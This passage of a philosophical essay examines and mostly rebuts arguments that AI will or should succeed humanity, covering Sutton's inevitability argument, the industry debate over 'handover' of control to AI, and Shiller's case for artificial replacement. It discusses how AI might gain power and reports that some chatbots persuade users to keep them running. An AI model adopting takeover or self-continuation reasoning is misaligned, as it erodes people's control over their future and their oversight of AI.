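Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked the milestones himself, so he combined 15 lists from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Combining lists guards against his own bias but not against one that all the sources share. Modern people compiled all of them, and they knew recent history best. A list made in 1500 of farming, writing, coinage, mechanical clocks and the printing press would have had intervals of about 6,200, 2,700, 1,900 and 150 years. A scholar who extended that pattern of shrinking intervals could have concluded that history was about to reach its climax.

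Some technologies have improved exponentially by a fixed measure, and Kurzweil also plots one such measure, the number of calculations per second that a given sum of money can buy. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, but it is about computers, and adding biological milestones such as the first mammals to the graph doesn't strengthen the evidence.

### How fast is AI improving, and why?

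The best evidence for rapid progress in AI comes from testing AI systems directly. In November 2026 the evaluation organization METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which reports how long a task AI models can complete half the time, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

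AI progress is a driven trend in McShea's sense, since new models usually outperform the ones they replace. Models improve because companies pay for more computing power and researchers find ways to get better results from the same amount. Companies expect to profit from better models, and they can't easily stop investing while their rivals continue.

Biology provides no evidence for or against continued progress in AI. Even if relative brain size had risen in every order of mammals, investors could still run out of money, and governments could still restrict AI. Nor does the lack of a detectable trend in bat brains prevent a company from improving its AI. Forecasting AI progress requires knowledge of chips, electricity, training methods, profits and law.

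### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

The strongest argument for succession also does without a biological trend. Sutton gave it to Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
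4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable, though he thinks it could turn out well or badly. His four-step argument could be persuasive without showing that succession is inevitable. If each step had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would have about a 66 percent chance of being true. For a 95 percent chance overall, each step would need to be almost 99 percent likely. Even if all four steps are true, AI might not replace humanity, because Sutton also counts augmented humans as successors.

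The claim that researchers will find out how intelligence works is plausible, because brains are physical systems and nothing obvious prevents people from understanding them. But building superintelligence may not require this understanding. Developers already build systems whose inner workings they largely can't explain, and Boudry and Friederich compare this to the way farmers bred crops before anyone understood genetics. If developers build superintelligence this way, Sutton's conclusion could still be right, but they would not understand what they had made. Sutton separated the age of design from the age of replication because he thought designers would have that understanding.

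Superintelligence is also likely to be possible, since there is no reason human brains should be the best that physics allows. In some fields AI already does things that no person had managed. Lo and Zhao describe an example involving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 of its agents, sharing their partial results, found the proof in about 88 hours, then took another 17 to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But Sutton's claim that researchers *won't* stop is a prediction about what people will decide.

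Human history gives some support to Sutton's claim about power. Boudry and Friederich attribute humanity's dominance over other animals to intelligence, especially collective intelligence, and note that people and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of all mammals by weight. But the most intelligent people often don't hold the most power, and chess programs have gained none despite surpassing human players long ago.

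A capable AI system would still need a way to gain power. It might seek resources for itself because they are useful for almost any goal. Some AI researchers expect this, though Boudry finds the argument weak. People might also hand power to AI, as in Hendrycks's account of companies that delegate one decision after another because their competitors do. This would require no ambition on the AI's part, but people could prevent it by agreeing on which decisions must stay with humans.

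Much of the argument therefore depends on its first step, that humanity lacks unity. Sutton is right that no one governs the world, and uncoordinated restraint would be unreliable. If ten organizations could each build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 35 percent. But countries can restrict one technology without a world government or a shared view of how the world should be run. The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed countries to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

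An agreement on AI would be much harder to reach than the one on ozone-destroying chemicals. Manufacturers had substitutes for most of those chemicals, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence might fear losing a war to one that hadn't. Hendrycks thinks that preventing the competition he fears is possible but would take unprecedented coordination. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *Evolvable AI* calls for centralized, absolute and complete human control over AI reproduction. No existing institution could enforce such control.

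These difficulties make succession more likely, but not inevitable, because people can still decide whether to attempt an agreement. Sutton discourages such grand plans. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and that people would do better to work toward their own local goals. If enough governments and companies took that advice, humanity would stay divided, which is a premise of his argument.

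## Would a trend toward intelligence make replacing humanity acceptable?

Sutton's four-step argument is a prediction, so even if it is sound, it doesn't show that anyone should welcome the outcome. Successionists who appeal to evolution use the history of life to argue that we should. If the biology had supported them, with intelligence rising in almost every branch of life and almost certain to keep rising, they could say that AI should replace humanity because this would be natural, because it is inevitable, or because more intelligent beings are more valuable. These arguments can fail even if the trend is real.

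### From natural to acceptable

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality kept moving, without explanation, from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. A successionist who argues from the history of life to what people should do needs a moral premise. The obvious candidate is that people should promote whatever evolution tends to produce, but few would accept this once they saw that they would also have to promote parasitism, which has evolved far more often than high intelligence. Calling the trend "progress" doesn't help either, because Ayala's definition of the word already includes a judgement that the later stages are better.

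In *Principia Ethica* (1903) the philosopher G. E. Moore accused Herbert Spencer of confusing "more evolved" with "better". Moore argued that "good" can't simply mean "more evolved", because anyone can sensibly ask whether a more evolved way of behaving is also a good one. By contrast, someone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried hasn't understood the word "bachelor". Moore added that "survival of the fittest", a phrase Spencer invented, means only the survival of whatever is fittest to survive. He acknowledged that Spencer also held that life is good if it contains more pleasure than pain. But that makes pleasure the moral standard, and evolution matters morally only if it tends to produce more of it.

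T. H. Huxley had already attacked Spencer's kind of ethics in a lecture at Oxford in 1893. If the climate cooled enough, he said, the fittest organisms might be lichens, diatoms and the microbes that turn snow red. Evolution had given people their worst impulses along with their best, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Huxley thought that societies improve morally by resisting the struggle for existence, such as by helping people who would otherwise die. He was one of Darwin's strongest supporters, and this view didn't require him to reject any evolutionary biology.

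A more modest argument is that extinction is normal. More than 99 percent of the species that have ever lived are gone, and ours will presumably follow, so AI would only be ending humanity sooner. The same reasoning would excuse murder, since every victim would have died eventually. An early extinction could also prevent a great many lives. If humanity lasts another million years, about the average for a mammal species, and births fall to a hundredth of today's 130 million or so a year, 1.3 trillion more people will be born, over ten times as many as have ever lived. And people don't usually accept an extinction just because its cause is natural. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to practise diverting a dangerous one.

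Many of the species in the 99 percent died out, but others changed so much over the generations that biologists give their descendants a different name. Nobody had to die early or go without children for earlier humans to become *Homo sapiens*. People slowly altering themselves might resemble that, but separately built machines displacing them would not.

### What evolution can tell us about ethics

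Many philosophers think that Moore's test proves less than he supposed. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and it turned out to be. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, such as well-being, even though the two words don't mean the same thing. Philosophers who believe something like this are called *ethical naturalists*, and if they are right, science can discover much about what is good. But a successionist would still have to show that evolution has been increasing that property. If goodness is well-being, larger fossil skulls are very poor evidence that it has increased.

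Philippa Foot proposed a more biological version in *Natural Goodness* (2001). An oak needs deep roots, and a wolf that eats without joining the hunt is defective as a wolf. Foot argued that human beings likewise need virtues such as honesty to live well as human beings. In this theory, facts about living things bear directly on ethics, but each kind of living thing has its own standard. A human life therefore can't fall short because some machine is more intelligent.

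Evolution could also help successionists by casting doubt on the feelings of people who disagree with them. Darwin wrote in 1871 that if people had been reared like hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". In 2012 the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that natural selection explains why people favour their relatives and their own groups, so the strength of these feelings is not evidence that they are justified. They said impartial concern for everyone is more trustworthy because selection doesn't explain it in the same way.

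This is a serious argument, but it also casts doubt on the value of pleasure. Selection explains why animals seek pleasure and avoid pain, just as it explains loyalty to one's own kind, and anyone who claims that artificial minds would have better lives is likely to rely on the value of pleasure. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that we know from experience that pleasure is good, but a parent might also claim to know from experience that loving a child is good.

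### From inevitable to acceptable

If nobody can prevent an event, nobody has a duty to prevent it or deserves blame when it happens, but that doesn't make the event good. The brightening Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, and the certainty of that outcome is not a reason to welcome it.

Even when an outcome is certain in the long run, its timing can matter a great deal. Suppose AI had a 1 percent chance each year of taking over from humanity. A takeover within 1,000 years would be 99.996 percent likely, so most people would call it inevitable. They would say the same if the chance were 10 percent a year. But the average wait would be 100 years at the lower rate and 10 years at the higher one, which could determine whether most people now alive live out their lives in a world still run by humans.

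Succession could also happen in different ways. Machines might seize power by force, or governments might transfer it gradually under laws that voters could repeal. The successor might be kind or cruel, conscious or not. Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, which is hard to reconcile with his view that people should embrace it if it is inevitable. If both outcomes are possible, it makes sense to work for the good one, which may require delaying succession.

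Believing that something is inevitable can also help bring it about. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and all withdraw their money. If every AI company assumes that its rivals will build superintelligence whatever happens, each has a reason to build it too, and the assumption comes true.

### The dispute over handing control to AI

In late 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly about *handover*, a milder outcome than extinction in which humans survive but let AI decide the direction of their future. This would still be a kind of succession, because AI would have replaced humanity as the leading form of intelligence.

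In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man who was building AI at one of the big companies. He expected an AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but superintelligence was something "which we cannot stop at this point", and he couldn't see where else humanity would go after that. He still thought AI rule would be much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die.

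He accepted rule by AI because he thought it was unavoidable and because he was comparing it with extinction. He didn't argue that it would be good. If AI rule and extinction are the only two possibilities, he is right to prefer AI rule. But he left out the possibility of not building superintelligence, and his only reason was that he believed nobody could stop it from being built.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave this attitude a name in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will increasingly control companies and governments. He said it existed because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agreed it was good. Ball himself detests the idea. He argued that believers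 told about today's AI five or ten years ago would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. This shows that they misjudged the speed, but people could still lose control slowly. Ball conceded that he might be wrong. If companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people, he thinks society may have to give up many of the basic principles of liberalism. According to a note in the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

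Some people defend handing control to AI on its merits. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and suggested prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". Alexander's case depends on people being able to confirm that the AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. She also asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Even a kind and competent ruler may have no right to rule people who never agreed to it.

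It is hard to tell how common this view is. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, so her figure may be little more than an impression.

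Writers disagree even about whether one company, Anthropic, supports handover. Amodei denied in November that he or Anthropic does, but Williams finds this hard to reconcile with Amodei's own writing and with more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. Jack Despain Zhou's *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide describing a future "utopia ruled by God in a box". In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches everything else Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval.

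Mowshowitz is more worried that no company has an alternative. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is a bad and unwanted solution, but that every other approach he has seen, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. He therefore agrees with the man Teslo met about what superintelligence would probably lead to, but he still considers building it a choice.

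Teslo has since said that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them, because they feel they can't stop on their own. Someone who feels this way believes that their own company can't prevent succession, not that succession is inevitable. They may well be right about their company, but a law binding every company could change that.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon offered a reason for the feeling of helplessness. He wrote that for decades the best predictor of an organization's success has been its conviction that powerful AI is coming, so organizations end up working to bring it about faster, whatever their original goal was. This may be a good explanation of why people give in, but it would not justify giving in, because it shows only which organizations are fittest to survive.

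People who call superintelligence inevitable may also benefit from that belief. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes technology leaders for claiming both that it is bound to arrive and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Their possible benefit is a reason to check the claim of inevitability carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

### From more intelligent to more valuable

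Sutton's preferred definition of intelligence concerns only the ability to achieve goals. It doesn't cover whether the goals are good, whether the being pursuing them feels anything, or whether its life is worth living.

A being is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that being. Nobody knows whether a machine could be conscious. Many philosophers think that the right kind of computation would be enough, whatever the computer is made of. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, in which case an ordinary computer would never have it, however intelligent it became. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance that current language models were conscious below 10 percent, but thought it was considerably higher for systems that might follow within a decade. Asking language models whether they are conscious doesn't help much, because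 they learn from human writing and would pick up human ways of talking about feelings whether or not they had any.

If the successors weren't conscious, they could fill the galaxy with great works with nobody to enjoy them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared such a future to "a Disneyland without children".

Humanity's replacements could be conscious and still be miserable. Greater intelligence wouldn't make their pleasures and pains count for more. Most people think a toothache matters as much in a toddler as in a professor, and a doctor with only one dose of medicine doesn't choose between patients by their intelligence.

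Successionists can reasonably answer that although people may treat each other as equals, they value themselves far above other animals and often cite intelligence as the reason. If intelligence justifies how humans treat pigs, it could also justify a superintelligence treating humans the same way. One possible reply is that humans have treated pigs badly and intelligence never justified it. Another is that the abilities that matter are those that make death a greater loss, such as making plans and caring about particular individuals, and that people already have them. But even people who think a human is worth a thousand mice don't usually conclude that the world would be better without mice.

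Intelligence doesn't guarantee good character. In 2012 Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about making paper clips. Some philosophers disagree because they think a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognize moral truths and act on them. If they are right, a superintelligence might be a better judge than we are of whether to replace humanity, and it might decide not to.

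### Would artificial successors live better lives?

A successionist can drop evolution and argue from the quality of the lives that AIs might have. The philosopher Derek Shiller did this in his 2017 article *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argued that if we can give future generations a much better world with a fairly small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. We may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever bodies and minds we choose, and we could make them healthier, happier and kinder than people. Shiller concluded that we should then engineer our own extinction, so that the planet's resources could go to beings with better lives. Nobody would have to be killed, since people could stop having children.

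Shiller's conclusion doesn't depend on any trend, and he doesn't value intelligence for its own sake. He also assumes that we could choose what our successors are like, which addresses the worry about their character but leaves out most of the practical difficulty. Suppose the human future scores 100 points and a future of happy artificial minds scores 300. If the successors have a 50 percent chance of being happy, a 30 percent chance of feeling nothing (0 points) and a 20 percent chance of being miserable (−300 points), replacing humanity scores 150 − 60 = 90 points on average, slightly less than the 100 points for keeping it.

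It would be much better to find out first whether the machines would be conscious. Suppose that waiting until we understood consciousness would reduce the value of the happy artificial future by a tenth, and that we would then replace humanity only if the successors really would be happy. The average would be 0.5 × 270 + 0.5 × 100 = 185 points. The numbers are invented, but waiting does well with many others because extinction, unlike waiting, is permanent. If we could never learn whether machines are conscious, waiting would be useless, but we would also never have good grounds for replacing ourselves with them.

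An argument like Shiller's is strongest under *utilitarianism*, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. But utilitarians also have reasons to be patient. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that reducing the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

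A utilitarian might not need human extinction. In 2021 Carl Shulman and Bostrom considered giving 99.99 percent of all resources to digital minds that could turn them into far more well-being than people can, and the remaining 0.01 percent to humanity. By utilitarian standards this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything, and if the resources included other star systems, it could still make people much richer than they are now. The compromise would be far less attractive on Earth alone, where 0.01 percent of the land is about 15,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Northern Ireland. Shiller was writing about this planet's resources, so the sooner AIs can live elsewhere, the weaker his argument is.

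Other philosophers reject the idea that we have a reason to create beings because they would be happy. In 1973 Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If he was right, artificial minds that are never created lose nothing. The same is true of humans who are never born, so nobody wrongs them by failing to create them. That leaves the interests of people alive now to consider.

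Those interests may be greater than Shiller allows. In 2013, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that everyone had become infertile. Nobody would die early, but no one else would be born. Scheffler thought that many people would fall into despair and that much of what they did, such as searching for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless. If so, ending humanity would be more than a small harm to the last generation. A successionist could reply that artificial successors would carry on some of our projects, but that might console a physicist more than someone who wanted grandchildren.

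Voluntary extinction also raises a problem of consent. If 99.9 percent of people agreed to have no children, more than 8 million would still refuse. Humanity could survive through them unless someone prevented them from having children. Any plan for voluntary extinction would need either force or unanimous agreement, which people have never reached on any subject.

### Are AIs our children?

Moravec's phrase "mind children" suggests a less calculating reason to accept succession. Good parents hope their children will outdo them, and they don't resent it when the children inherit the world. AI inherits a lot from humanity, since it learns from what people have written. Sutton told Patel that it is up to us whether we see AIs as offspring to be proud of or strangers to be horrified by.

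The economist Robin Hanson strengthens this argument by pointing out that our biological descendants will change too. People living 10,000 years from now may find our values as strange as we find those of the Stone Age, and we don't think this gives us a right to prevent them from existing. If we can accept descendants who share few of our values, he asks, why should it matter whether they are biological?

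Being replaced differs from having strange descendants, partly because human values change while people raise, teach and argue with their own children. Parents and children also have bodies with the same needs, so even a very strange future human would know hunger, friendship and grief. The strangeness of distant descendants is a reason to be modest about controlling the future, but it doesn't justify bringing about the greatest change we can as soon as possible.

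The comparison with parents also fails to support succession for a more basic reason. Children normally inherit from their own parents, after those parents have lived out their lives. A parent can leave a daughter the family house, but not the neighbors' houses. A few companies are building the most advanced AI, and if it replaced humanity, it would inherit from more than 8 billion people, most of whom had no part in creating it. Parents also wait to see what kind of person a child turns out to be before handing over the car keys, however clever the child is.

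Ginevra Lily Davis, whose essay Teslo discusses, goes further than Moravec and proposes that creating our successors might be humanity's purpose. She writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Natural selection has no foresight, so this can't be literally true. Noses are good for holding up glasses, but they didn't evolve for that. People can make creating AI their own purpose, but they then have to defend that choice, and others may choose differently.

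### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

When Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist", he used a word that the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). The word likens favouring one's own species to racism. Singer argued that equal suffering matters equally, whatever species the sufferer belongs to.

This is a strong reason to care about how AIs feel, if they feel anything. If a conscious AI could suffer as much as a person, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering because it is made of silicon. But giving AIs equal consideration doesn't by itself justify replacing humanity with them. People have interests too, such as continuing to live, raising children and having some say in how society is run, and Singer's principle requires anyone who decides humanity's fate to count them. The charge of speciesism is effective against someone who thinks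 AIs could never matter morally, but much less so against someone who only objects to being replaced by them.

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that preferring humans needs no further defence. In an essay published posthumously in 2006, he imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who conclude, after fair consideration, that it would be best to remove us. He thought the only question left for us would be "Which side are you on?" Singer objected that a racist could ask the same question. Williams had tried to block this comparison by arguing that racists usually feel a need to invent faults in the people they despise, whereas we already accept being human as a reason to help someone. Neither has clearly won this argument, and someone who finds Singer more convincing needs a defence of humanity that doesn't rely on taking sides.

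The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who didn't have AI in mind, argued that if something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it, even if we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. A museum shouldn't destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, and we wouldn't replace a friend with a kinder one. An impartial alien could apply the same principle to humanity, so it isn't prejudice in favour of one's own kind. It would also apply to conscious AIs once they existed. But Cohen didn't think that existing value outweighs everything else, so his principle might allow humanity to be replaced if the successors' lives were enormously better and there were no room for both.

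Attachment to other humans also has limits. Parents may feed their own children before other people's, but they may not harm other people's children to give their own a small advantage. By the same standard, people could refuse to hand the world over to AIs and still have duties toward them. Anyone who believes AIs may turn out to be conscious therefore has a reason not to create huge numbers of them before knowing what they would need.

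### Why do these ideas spread?

Kulveit offers an explanation for why people believe in successionism that doesn't depend on whether it is true. People who build AI often find their work exciting and important, but many of them also think it might kill everyone. Holding both thoughts is uncomfortable, and a story in which AI's triumph is good removes the discomfort by making them heroes on the right side of history. Kulveit thinks such stories emerge through cultural evolution, without anyone designing them, because people tend to repeat ideas that relieve an inner conflict.

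He adds that AI systems may spread softer versions of the same ideas. Chatbots that claim to be conscious or form close bonds with users can persuade those users to keep them running and recommend them to others. Some of these chatbots describe humans and AI as partners in a cosmic process, so their users pick up that idea.

The man Teslo met doesn't quite fit Kulveit's account, because he hadn't convinced himself that the outcome was good. But believing that nobody can stop AI could relieve the same discomfort in another way, since people aren't to blame for failing to prevent something unavoidable.

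The account is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, for instance by checking whether people become more sympathetic to successionism after taking a job in AI. One could tell a similar story about people who fear AI, who may enjoy knowing an important secret that others ignore, so if such a story were enough to refute a belief, it would refute both sides.

An explanation like this can reduce the weight we give to a belief's popularity. Suppose 40 percent of AI workers would come to accept succession whether it was good or bad, because they would find it equally comforting either way. Learning that 40 percent do accept it would then give us no information about whether it is good. Ruse's history of biology gives a similar reason to put less weight on the popularity of belief in evolutionary progress, which many biologists seem to have taken from their hopes for society.

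Kulveit thinks successionism is false, and he has said that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of it he discusses. But Shiller, a philosopher, published a defense of a very similar view years before the current AI boom. Whatever led him or anyone else to accept his conclusion, those who reject it have to show which of his premises is wrong.
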